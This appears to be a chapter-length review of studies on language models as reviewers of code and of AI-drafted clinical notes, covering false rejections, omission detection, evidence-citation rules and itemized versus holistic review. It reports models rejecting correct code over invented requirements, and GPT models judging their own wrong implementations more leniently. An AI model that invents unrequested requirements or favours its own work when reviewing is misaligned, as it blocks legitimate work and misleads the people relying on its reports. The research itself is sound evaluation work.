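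Large language models can give such verdicts without special training, but most of the evidence about their verdicts comes from code. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies that used these models to judge software artifacts. Of these, 27 had models judge generated code, and only one had them judge whether a system specification fulfils its requirements.

### Correct and buggy versions of the same function

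Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of a short Python function and an implementation, and asked whether the code met the description. The models could not run anything. Each task appeared twice, once with a correct implementation and once with a buggy one, so a model that always gave the same answer would be wrong half the time.

The tasks, over 700 in all, came from three public collections: HumanEval and MBPP, which contain small programming exercises, and QuixBugs, which contains classic algorithms with known bugs. Jin and Chen tried three prompts:

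1. The *direct* prompt asks only for a yes or no.
2. The *explain* prompt asks for a yes or no and then a short reason.
3. The *full* prompt asks for a yes or no and, if the answer is no, an explanation and a corrected version of the code.

A false rejection here is a "no" to correct code, which is a false alarm about the whole function. A false acceptance is a "yes" to buggy code. The table gives the rates for HumanEval.

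| Model | False rejections, direct | False rejections, full | False acceptances, direct | False acceptances, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

With the full prompt, GPT-4o accepted 4 fewer buggy functions and rejected 77 more correct ones. Its false rejection rate also rose in the other two collections, to 87.9% in MBPP and 60% in QuixBugs. An earlier version of the study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), reported that asking for explanations and corrections led to more misjudgments.

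This is surprising because people often ask a model to explain itself in the hope of getting a more careful answer. But these prompts ask for the verdict first, so the explanation comes too late to inform it. Simply being asked to explain and repair seems to make the model more likely to answer "no". A prompt that asks for the evidence first might well produce different results, but Jin and Chen did not test one.

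The explain prompt alone raised GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval to 58.5%, but slightly lowered those of Gemini and Mistral. Mistral's false acceptances doubled to 14.6%.

Half of the test code was buggy, but most code in practice is correct, so false alarms would outnumber real findings. If 100 of a team's 1,000 functions were buggy and GPT-4o made errors at its HumanEval rates, 29% of the functions it flagged with the direct prompt would be buggy, as would 13% of those it flagged with the full prompt.

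### Unsupported errors and invented requirements

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. Four kinds made up 87% of them:

- Unsupported logic errors (48.2%): the model claims that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often without an example that anyone could check.
- Invented requirements (14.1%): the model demands something that the description never asks for. It might, for instance, reject a function that adds two numbers because the function doesn't check that its inputs are numbers.
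- Boundary errors (13.2%): the model claims that a loop or comparison is off by one when it isn't.
- Misread descriptions (11.7%): the model mistakes one condition for another.

The models mostly made false claims about what the code does or what it has to do. They rarely objected to speed or style, so telling them to ignore style would not have helped much.

The explanation sometimes contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o, which also judged whether the two agreed, found 61 contradictions in its own answers. In 93% of them, the verdict was "no" but the explanation described acceptable code. Gemini had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of them the verdict was "yes" but the explanation described a defect. A program that reads only the verdict would miss these contradictions.

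A model can correctly reject code but misidentify the bug. When GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval functions under the full prompt, its explanation matched the symptom 98% of the time but the type of bug only 59% of the time. In one case from the study, a function that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The reviewing model reported missing logic, though the only fault was the wrong value. The five models identified missing logic better than any other type of bug, with 81% correct, but this may partly be because they tend to describe all sorts of bugs as something missing, so the figure may overstate how well they find omissions.

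### Testing the model's own repair

Jin and Chen also proposed a way to catch false rejections. When a model says no and supplies a corrected version, a program runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. There are four main outcomes:

- Both versions pass and give the same outputs. The repair was unnecessary, so the verdict changes to yes.
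- The original passes and the repair fails. The repair made things worse, and the verdict again changes to yes.
- The original fails and the repair passes. The fault was real, and the verdict stays no.
- Both versions fail. The program falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the model again, up to twice, with the failed tests as guidance. If that doesn't settle the matter, the original verdict stands.

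In a fresh run with the full prompt, the filter cut GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 70.7% to 23.2%, while false acceptances rose from 0% to 1.8%. Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP.

These gains depend on good tests. The filter uses the benchmark's own test suite, which a correct function should pass, and a team with tests that good would have little need for a model's judgment. The remaining false rejections probably come from bad extra tests or from answers without a usable repair.

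The filter could also hide omissions. Missing features often have no tests, because whoever forgot the feature probably forgot the test too. In the password-reset example, the code never signs the user out of other sessions (R5), and none of the three existing tests covers sessions. A reviewer would rightly report the omission and add the missing call, but both versions would pass the existing tests with the same outputs. Unless one of the extra tests happened to cover sessions, the filter would classify the repair as unnecessary and change a correct finding into a wrong "yes".

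The experiment has other limits. The functions are short and self-contained. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five models, dates from September 2025. The models see one description per prompt and give one verdict on the whole description, even when it contains several requirements, so the study doesn't compare itemized with holistic review. The study also used only one wording of each prompt, and the wording clearly matters.

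### What the 2026 models get wrong

Newer models make different mistakes. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches (proposed code changes) for the web framework Django. AI agents had written the patches to fix problems described in real issue reports. All 90 passed the usual tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, nearly all because they failed a stricter set. The researchers let the reviewers open files and run code, and told them to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

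The models accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and its effort setting, which controls how much work it does before answering. They rejected only 6% to 20% of the correct ones. Raising the effort setting from low to high for Opus 5.5, the largest of the three, cut false acceptances from 67% to 45%, while false rejections stayed at 2 of 35. The extra work therefore improved its verdicts, whereas asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a repair had mainly made it stricter.

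The 27 false rejections also looked different from GPT-4o's. Only one described a defect that did not occur. Eighteen pointed to a real weakness that the official fix shares, and 15 demanded more than the issue asked for; some did both. Running the code probably helped, since most rejections included either an input and its result or a command that the reviewer had run. Running code can show whether a defect exists, but not whether anyone required the behaviour. Language models sorted the rejections into these categories, and no person checked their work.

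Some of the acceptances counted as false may also have been correct. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the defect that the stricter test looks for but still passed the patch. Shen and colleagues had a model judge whether each issue required the tested behaviour. It answered yes for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, no for 32 and unclear for 14, and it did not assess the other 3. At medium and high effort, Opus accepted just one of the 6. A numbered list of requirements, agreed before the review, would have removed much of the doubt about what each issue required.

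Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran a larger test in the same month. Ten models from 2026 each reviewed 1,090 pairs of implementations. Each pair contained one correct and one wrong implementation, both written by the same AI for the same request. The requests were typically about 500 words, and the reviewers could write and run their own tests. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

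The models differed far more in strictness than in their ability to tell good code from bad. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% and rejected 58%. Opus judged both implementations in a pair correctly in only 19% of cases, and Astra in 9%. The three GPT models were also more lenient towards their own work, although nobody told them who had written it. They accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of those written by other models.

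This was a hard test because an agent had already submitted the wrong implementations as finished, so the obvious mistakes were mostly gone. Some had also broken a feature from an earlier request, and the current request may not mention that feature. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that a second model, given the whole request and asked for a single verdict, will catch what the first one missed.

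*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether organizing the evidence by requirement helps reviewers. The reviewers, mostly older models, assessed 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems. Of the 101 defective attempts, 76 had left something out. In one of them, Django was supposed to reject anything other than true or false for a certain setting. GPT-5.4's check looked right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the check still accepted 1.

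The researchers also deleted one branch of logic from each of 15 correct patches and told the reviewers what might be missing. The hints raised the share of omissions caught from 53% to 100% for GPT-4.1 and from 7% to 100% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. This supports listing requirements one by one, although the researchers already knew what was missing.

When reviewers of real patches received an organized summary of the changes, the requirements and possible gaps that nobody had verified, they caught more defects but also rejected more acceptable patches. In 32 attempts, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects and rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. In the remaining 122 attempts, five of the six reviewers improved on both measures when they also received the official test results. Those tests also defined the right answers, so this shows only that the models can use decisive evidence.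 With automatically generated checks instead, the false rejection rate was still 66%.

### Changing unsupported verdicts to "unknown"

One safeguard is to ignore any verdict that comes without evidence. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) built this rule into a program that generates several answers to a problem, checks them against a list of conditions and tries to repair the best ones.

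1. Before the model sees any answer, the program fixes the list of conditions. Some are general, such as correct handling of boundary cases, and the model derives others from the problem statement. Each of these must be something that a reviewer can check on its own.
2. The program splits the answer into numbered evidence records. For code, these include the code itself and the results of compiling it and running the public tests. Each record holds the exact text and a label such as E000001.
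3. The model receives the problem, one condition and the records that bear on it. The prompt also describes what would support the condition and what would disprove it, and warns that "Agent claims are not proof".
4. The model writes a brief reason, then the numbers of the records it relies on, and only then the verdict: satisfied, violated or unknown. "Satisfied" needs concrete support, and "violated" needs a concrete counterexample. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the model should answer "unknown".
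5. The program checks the citation. If the model answered "satisfied" or "violated" without valid evidence, the program changes the verdict to "unknown".

In step 4, the reason and citations come before the verdict, so they can influence it. Jin and Chen's prompts use the reverse order. To save calls, the program first checks all the conditions for an answer together and uses the single-condition prompt only for verdicts that could change the ranking. If three or more verdicts on essential conditions are mostly "unknown", or if every answer scores badly, it writes new answers.

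Tomihari and Ichikawa measured how often the final answer was correct, using two models on eight sets of coding, mathematics and science problems. Compared with a method that only ranks the original answers, theirs did better in 9 of the 16 combinations, equally well in 4 and worse in 3. Most differences were around one percentage point or less. In one coding set, their method solved 18 of the 117 problems where all five of Gemma 4's original answers were wrong. These figures are for the whole program, including the repairs, so they do not show how often the evidence rule changed a verdict or whether the change was right.

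The password-reset example shows how the rule might handle an invented requirement. Suppose a reviewer checks R3, that the link works only once, and answers "violated" because the code accepts a new password of any length. The specification doesn't mention length. To keep this verdict, the reviewer has to cite a record of a link working twice. No such record exists, and the result of test T2 shows the opposite. If the reviewer cites nothing, the program changes "violated" to "unknown", and the programmer doesn't receive a false report. But R3 is met, so someone still has to check the row again.

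The reviewer could also cite line 17, which saves the new password without checking its length. The line exists, so a program that only looks up the line number would accept the verdict. Jin and Chen suggest making the reviewer quote the exact clause it says the code violates and give an input and output as a counterexample. A program can search the specification for the quoted words, and it would find no clause about password length. If the reviewer quoted the single-use clause instead, its counterexample would have to be a link that works twice, which a test could disprove.

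The rule needs an adjustment for omissions. Applied literally, it would change the correct finding on R5 to "unknown" because there is no line of code to cite, and the finding would be easy to miss among the unresolved rows. The reviewer's note of its search should therefore count as evidence. Stronger evidence would come from a test that signs in on two browsers, resets the password on one, and checks whether the other is still signed in.

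## Whole-note and fact-by-fact review of clinical notes

In the password-reset example, the reviewer noticed the missing sign-out because the specification listed sign-out as a separate item. A reviewer without such a list seems more likely to overlook it, but the experiments on code only partly test this. The fullest comparison of whole-document and item-by-item review comes from medicine, where AI systems now write up doctors' consultations. That comparison builds on a simpler test in which language models had to spot deleted lines.

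### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. For example, the copy of a sequence that runs 117, 121, 125, 129 might lack the 121. A short program could solve the task perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line.

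The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, reached an average F1 of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 69.6%. On code changes, no model scored above 40%. The researchers also tested three of the models on text where they had inserted lines from the Harry Potter books instead of deleting lines. These models found the insertions with an F1 of nearly 99.5% in poems and at least 86% in code changes. On deletions in the same kinds of text, they scored between 29% and 74%. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a line from Harry Potter is easy to spot in a code change.

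Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the Transformer, the type of neural network behind these models. As a Transformer processes a text, it computes how strongly to draw on each piece, a mechanism known as attention. A deleted line leaves no piece to draw on. To test this, the researchers put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and two weaker models gained at least as much. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where the gap is, which would help almost any reader.

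Fu and colleagues point out that even a perfect score would leave the harder problem unsolved. Their models had the complete original to compare with. Someone reviewing a clinical note has only a transcript of the conversation, which is worded and ordered differently from the note, and has to work out what the note should contain.

### Building a note with one known omission

An ambient scribe is software that drafts a clinical note from the audio of a consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes. A common safeguard is to have a second language model compare the draft with the transcript. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well this works. The study comes from Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems.

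The researchers first needed notes with exactly one known fault. They built their own standard from the transcripts because they could not assume that doctors' own notes were correct. When a model audited 98 such notes from two public collections of mock consultations, it found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. The average was about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

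1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that a complete note should contain, each with a supporting quotation. Three more calls check the list for unsupported facts, trivial ones and anything that could not have come from the transcript.
2. A model corrects the doctor's note against the transcript and the list. The result is the clean note.
3. A model marks every place where the clean note states a given fact, and a model from another developer checks the marks.
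4. A program deletes one fact, either everywhere or only at its main statement. Sometimes a model then tidies the grammar.
5. Two models from different developers check that the right text is gone, that the other facts are still there and that the note reads naturally.

Step 1 appears to be reliable. The writers of 27 invented consultations had also listed the facts in them, and the model recovered 646 of the 650. Deleting a fact completely was harder. About a third of the facts appeared more than once in the clean notes, and step 5 rejected 55 of the 126 attempts at complete deletion, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the cut was visible.

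With material from an earlier version of the benchmark, this gave 293 notes with an omission, 202 with a commission, and the 112 clean notes they came from. The fact is completely gone from 150 of the notes with an omission. A fragment remains in 86, and the other 57 still state the fact in full elsewhere.

Each fact also has a severity grade. Losing a *critical* fact, such as a drug allergy, could change what a doctor does or create a safety risk. Losing a *supporting* fact weakens the record but is unlikely to change the patient's care, and losing a *peripheral* one has no plausible clinical consequence. Two models grade each fact using a written rubric, and if they disagree, the lower grade counts.

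### Paired discrimination

Because every flawed note has a clean version, the researchers could ask whether a reviewer gives the flawed note the lower score. They call the result paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = (pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

Paired discrimination is 0.5 for a reviewer that can't tell the two notes apart and 1 for a perfect one. Counting half of the ties prevents a misleading comparison between coarse and fine scores. One of the designs below scored the flawed note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and tied in 63%, which gives 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585. When the researchers averaged eight scores for each note instead of taking one, the flawed note scored lower in 43% of the pairs and tied in 41%. Paired discrimination rose only to 0.634, because averaging had broken many of the former ties in both directions.

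In a hospital, the reviewer has to decide whether to flag a single note without a clean version to compare it with. The study therefore reports both the detection rate, which is the share of notes with an omission that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean notes that it flags. The researchers considered a reviewer usable if its false alarm rate was at most 10% and its detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by more than chance.

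### Eight ways of asking for one overall judgment

The researchers tested eight holistic designs, which combined three two-way choices. The prompt asked only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether the note leaves out anything important. The model answered either with yes or no or with a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, with the eight results averaged. The model was GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off to keep costs and waiting times realistic.

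| Prompt asks about | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Detection of omissions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
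| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight designs were good at detecting added or altered content, with paired discrimination between 0.79 and 0.94, but they scored only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The low omission scores in the first four rows are not very surprising, because those prompts included no question about missing content. The prompts in the last four rows did include one, and those designs still scored only a little above chance. None of the eight was usable on single notes. The two designs that caught about 40% of the omissions also flagged about a third of the clean notes.

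The commissions all came from the earlier version of the benchmark, so they might have been easier for some unrelated reason. When the researchers left out the older omissions, the gap for the best design grew slightly, from 0.305 to 0.329. The same design also did well on physician-labelled errors from a separate collection, with a paired score of 0.827, so its skill with commissions is not just a product of this benchmark.

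Fox and colleagues explain the gap much as Fu and colleagues do. A reviewer can point to a wrong dose in a note, but if the note leaves out an allergy, every sentence in it may be true, and asking "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to look up.

### Remedies that didn't work

Three changes each raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.04 to 0.05 on average: asking about completeness, using a score, and asking eight times. They mainly made the reviewer stricter or more lenient about all notes, so detection and false alarms rose or fell together.

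The wording of the instruction helped a little. Composo's own commercial reviewer scored 0.518 with a prompt that included "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that passage lowered the score to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised it to 0.556 and nearly doubled detection, to 25.6%. The reviewer flagged 12.1% of clean notes with each of the three wordings. A carefully written prompt with eight worked examples reached 0.639.

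The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. It runs a prompt on examples, has a second model read the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrites that score better. The best new prompt for a holistic reviewer raised paired discrimination by 0.073 on the 20 consultations that GEPA used to choose among rewrites, but by only 0.004 on 47 consultations that it had never used. The larger gain was probably luck in a small sample, which is a risk for any team that tunes a reviewer on a few dozen examples.

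GEPA tested every prompt in these searches with reasoning switched off, a handicap that only became clear later. One prompt it wrote in an earlier search told the model to list the facts in the transcript before checking the note, but the model had no room to write that list.

### The fact-by-fact pipeline

The itemized method resembles the procedure that built the benchmark.

1. **List the facts.** Claude Opus 5 reads the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note. A program checks the prompt for passages from the note and stops if it finds one, since a list written with the note in view could easily repeat the note's gaps.
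2. **Grade them.** GPT-5.5 removes facts that are unsupported, duplicated or too minor for a note, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 remain.
3. **Check each one.** GPT-5.4 receives the note and the numbered facts and answers for every number whether the fact is fully present, partly present or absent. The prompt leaves out the grades so that they can't influence how hard the model looks.
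4. **Look again.** GPT-5.5 gets a second chance to find the facts marked absent. It must quote the passage that contains the fact, and a program confirms that the quotation is really in the note.
5. **Decide.** The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Step 3 uses what the researchers call closed verdicts, where the model must choose among a few fixed answers about one named fact. For example, "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" is a closed question, while "Is anything missing?" is open.

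The second look reversed 79 of 299 judgments that a fact was absent, but made no measurable difference to the results for whole notes. Checking that quotations exist takes little compute, but it added little here because the program rejected none.

The pipeline flagged 72 of the 293 notes with an omission (24.6%) and 3 of the 112 clean notes (2.7%). It caught 39.7% of the critical omissions. Flagging notes for missing supporting facts too would have raised detection to 59.0%, but it would also have raised false alarms to 35.7%, partly because good notes often leave those facts out.

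The other method that worked was GEPA's inventory prompt, now with reasoning switched on. The prompt, about 9,000 characters long, instructs the model to list the important facts in the transcript, check whether the note contains them, check every statement in the note against the transcript, and then score the note from 0 to 10. With reasoning on, the model gave most clean notes a 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. This caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 58.9% of the critical omissions, and flagged 6.2% of the clean notes.

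Suppose that 200 of a clinic's 1,000 notes have an omission like those in the benchmark. At these rates, the reviewers would produce roughly the following flags:

| Reviewer | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best holistic design | 17 | 52 | 24% | 183 |
| Pipeline | 49 | 22 | 69% | 151 |
| Long prompt, three runs | 74 | 50 | 60% | 126 |

A flag from the holistic reviewer would give the clinic almost no information, since 20% of all notes have an omission anyway. The other two reviewers are clearly better, but they still miss most of the omissions.

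The pipeline costs about $0.45 per note, mostly for the grading in step 2, or about $0.14 if several notes share one transcript. The long prompt costs about $0.046 per run, so three runs also cost about $0.14. The pipeline's flags are easier to act on because each includes the missing fact and its grade. The researchers used only the score from the long prompt, although the prompt also includes an instruction to list missing content.

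### Why an average hides the missing fact

The pipeline produces about 38 verdicts per note. If these are combined into the share of facts that the note covers, one missing fact lowers that share by only 1/38, or about 2.6 percentage points. Clean notes differ from each other by more than this, because the checker sometimes overlooks a fact or the list contains something that a good note can leave out.

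If the checker fails to find two minor facts in a clean note, the note's coverage is 36/38, or 94.7%. A note that lacks only the patient's drug allergy has a coverage of 37/38, or 97.4%. Any threshold that flags the second note also flags the first.

In the experiment, clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, even though the pipeline's average gave critical facts four times the weight of peripheral ones. With the threshold set for a 2.1% false alarm rate, the average caught 10 of the 131 notes with an omission. The rule about critical facts, applied to the same verdicts, caught 27 at the same false alarm rate.

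This also explains how a method can do well on paired discrimination and poorly on single notes. A simpler version of the pipeline, which skips the grading and the second look and only calculates the share of facts present, scored 0.786 on the paired measure. If the clean note covers 37 of 38 facts and the flawed one covers 36, the simpler pipeline correctly ranks the clean note higher. Without the clean note for comparison, there is no way to tell whether 36 is low for this note. On single notes, the simpler pipeline caught only 16.0% of omissions, with a false alarm rate of 8.5%.

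The researchers thought of the rule about critical facts only after seeing these results, so the comparison is less convincing than a planned test would be. But the rule did at least as well on the 162 omissions that weren't used to design it, catching 27.8% of them.

The rule also depends on the model's grades. Without seeing those grades, a physician called only one of ten facts that had triggered the rule critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician accepted six as critical and considered all ten important.

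### The list, the reasoning and the closed verdicts

The pipeline differs from a holistic reviewer in several ways, so the researchers added its features separately. Every test used the same 131 omissions, with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer.

| Review of the note | Reasoning | Paired, omissions | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | Off | 0.570 | 3 |
| One overall score, with the fact list in the prompt | Off | 0.634 | 1 |
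| One overall score | High | 0.670 | 3 |
| One overall score, with the fact list in the prompt | High | 0.699 | 1 |
| A present-or-absent verdict on each fact | Off | 0.786 | 3 |

Giving the model the list without asking for separate verdicts produced about a third of the improvement. (The 0.634 matches the best design's figure in the earlier table only by coincidence.) More reasoning produced about half, and the two together produced slightly more than half. Closed verdicts did better than the list and extra reasoning combined, even with reasoning off. The two single-run results are less certain, since the plain reviewer's three runs ranged from 0.508 to 0.603.

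An overall score seems to discard much of what the model could find. Even when it had the list, GPT-5.4 with reasoning off gave only four different scores to 198 notes. A reviewer that reads a list of requirements and then gives a single grade is therefore still close to doing holistic review.

But asking for separate answers is not enough by itself. Another reviewer in the study wrote a checklist of about 25 items from each transcript and answered every item, but it scored 0.647 on the full set of omissions, while a cruder program with about 62 facts per consultation scored 0.817. The shorter checklist probably had no item for many of the deleted facts, and closed verdicts on the listed items can't reveal a missing one. On the 131 omissions, the 62-fact program did about as well as the pipeline with 39 facts, so longer lists stopped helping at some point.

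### Does the benchmark favour the pipeline?

The benchmark's answer key is a list of facts that a model extracted from the transcript. The pipeline's first step uses the same model to extract a list of facts from the transcript, so its success could reflect only its similarity to the answer key.

Fox and colleagues give three replies. First, the 62-fact program, which has its own prompts and uses GPT-5.4 to list the facts, scored 0.801 on the same 131 omissions, so the result does not depend on one model writing both lists. Second, the benchmark's fact lists recovered almost everything that human authors had listed. Third, a physician read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best holistic reviewer disagreed. Without knowing which reviewer had said what, the physician decided whether a particular fact was in each note and agreed with the pipeline all ten times. However, the physician was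 the study's lead author, and in two of the ten cases the holistic reviewer may have been reacting to a different fault.

These replies are a good answer to the suspicion that the pipeline merely recognizes one model's habits, but they don't show that the omissions matter. A doctor may leave a fact out on purpose to keep a note short, and the physician in the test checked whether the fact was there, not whether it should have been. No independent clinician has judged whether the benchmark's omissions are real documentation failures, which the researchers call the main open question about its validity.

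The company's commercial interest is another reason for care, since it sells evaluation tools and designed the pipeline. But it published the benchmark, prompts and judgments, so others can repeat most of the work. The results are also not especially favorable to the company, since its own reviewer did little better than chance on omissions.

### Restated and invented facts

Both methods almost always miss a deletion when the deleted fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the long prompt flagged 4, a proportion close to its false-alarm rate. If these notes were excluded, the detection rate would be 30.5% for the pipeline and 44.1% for the long prompt.

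It's debatable whether these cases are failures, since a doctor who reads the whole note can still find the fact. But the surviving statement is usually under a different heading. For example, the examination section may no longer mention a finding that the diagnosis still refers to, and a colleague who reads only the examination section would be misled. The pipeline correctly reports that the fact is somewhere in the note. To catch the problem, the list would have to include where each fact belongs.

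The pipeline is also poor at catching commissions. Its coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.661 on them, compared with 0.939 for the best holistic design. An invented symptom doesn't remove any fact from the list, so coverage stays the same. A traceability matrix has the same weakness when nobody traces backward from the artifact to the requirements. The long prompt has the model check in both directions, and it scored 0.978 on commissions. A team using the pipeline would need a second reviewer to check that the transcript supports the note.

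### Other models, real notes and human reviewers

The case against holistic review is weaker with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with this model, whose reasoning they could reduce but not switch off. With the simple prompt that asks for one score, it flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the clean ones, compared with 4.7% and 5.7% for GPT-5.4. It was still much better at detecting commissions than omissions, with paired scores of 0.961 and 0.683. On the smaller set, at the same false alarm rate of 2.1%, the pipeline with Gemini as the checker caught 22.1% of the omissions and the holistic review caught 16.5%, a modest advantage for the pipeline, which costs far more.

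The simple prompt did better still when the researchers flagged everything that Gemini scored below a full 10, catching 44.9% of omissions with 9.6% false alarms. They chose this threshold after seeing the scores, as they did for the long prompt, so neither threshold may work on other notes. They did not test whether the simple prompt would allow such a threshold with GPT-5.4 and reasoning switched on, but its paired score in that setup was 0.670, practically the same as the long prompt's 0.669. The long prompt's success may therefore owe more to the reasoning than to the instruction to make an inventory. The clearest evidence for itemized review is the advantage of the closed verdicts, which appeared with both models.

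All these figures come from notes with one artificial fault. The researchers also tested three of the reviewers on 261 notes from commercial scribes. An earlier audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of those notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174.

| Reviewer, with its original threshold | Detection | Flags on notes without a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Best holistic design | 29.9% | 9.8% |
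| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Long prompt, one run | 85.1% | 44.2% |

All the rates rose because real notes leave out more. The pipeline found about two facts absent per note, compared with about one in the benchmark. Some of the flags in the last column are probably correct, since the audit may have missed omissions. With a new threshold, the long prompt caught 32.2% at a 5.2% false-alarm rate, slightly more than the holistic design caught and with about half the false alarms. The threshold therefore has to be reset for each new source of notes, which requires a set of notes known to be good. For 34 of the 45 notes that the pipeline flagged correctly, the flag appeared to match the omission that the audit had confirmed.

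Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but they cite two studies that did. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as other errors. In the other study, clinicians who had the source document in front of them found about half of the omissions. People may therefore not have the particular difficulty with omissions that language models have, although they also miss many. The tasks differ too much to tell whether a physician would do better than the pipeline on these notes.

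### From transcript facts to requirements

A specification already lists much of what the artifact must contain, so a software reviewer can skip the most resource-intensive part of the pipeline. The reviewer still has to split the specification into requirements, and should do so before looking at the artifact, for the same reason that the pipeline hides the note in step 1.

The argument against averages applies even more strongly to software. One unaddressed requirement would lower the share of requirements met by 20 percentage points in the password-reset example, which has five requirements, and nobody would overlook that, but it would lower the share by only half a point in a specification with 200. A system that meets 99.5% of its requirements could be missing a minor label or a safeguard against the engine cutting out early.

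Closed verdicts are harder to transfer to requirements. A fact is present in a note if the note states it, and the checker can see the whole note at once. A requirement often concerns behaviour that depends on code in several files. If the checker could choose only "present" or "absent" for R2, the expiry of the reset link, it might well choose "present" because the code stores an expiry time. R2 would first have to be split into two narrower questions: whether the code stores the time, and whether it refuses a link after that time. Even then, the reviewer has to find the right files, and the experiments with eTour, iTrust and Dronology show how often this fails.

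It's also unclear how many false alarms a reviewer of software would raise. A good clinical note can leave out many of the facts in a conversation. When the researchers flagged a note for any absent fact, using the simpler pipeline without grades, they flagged 72.3% of the clean notes. Software has to meet every requirement that applies, so a reviewer can report each unaddressed one without first deciding whether it matters. False alarms should therefore be rarer with requirements if most of those on notes came from facts that a doctor could reasonably leave out. But the checker may instead have overlooked facts that were in the notes, and that kind of error could be just as common with software, or more common in a large codebase. The study doesn't separate the two causes.

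## Missing list entries and faults of the whole: two studies

With a good list, separate verdicts catch omissions that one overall score hides, as happened with the clinical notes. But a reviewer that works down a list doesn't check requirements missing from it. Because it judges each requirement separately, it can also miss a fault that arises only from two requirements in combination. One study from 2026 deals with incomplete lists, and another compares judging the parts of a piece of work with judging the whole.

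### Why no reviewer can certify a list by testing entries

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine answer keys, test suites and similar lists that language models write and that define what counts as correct. Such a list can contain an entry that doesn't belong, which they call an over-inclusion, or lack one that belongs.

Suppose an order in a web shop can have six statuses: placed, paid, packed, shipped, delivered and returned. Someone copies them into a checklist but leaves out "returned". A reviewer receives the checklist and can ask a clerk, who is always right, whether a particular word is a valid status. The reviewer asks about the five listed words and gets five yeses, then asks about "cancelled" and "lost" and gets two noes. All seven answers would have been the same if the shop had only those five statuses, so the reviewer can't tell from them whether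 the checklist is complete. If the checklist had wrongly included "cancelled", asking about each entry would have exposed the mistake.

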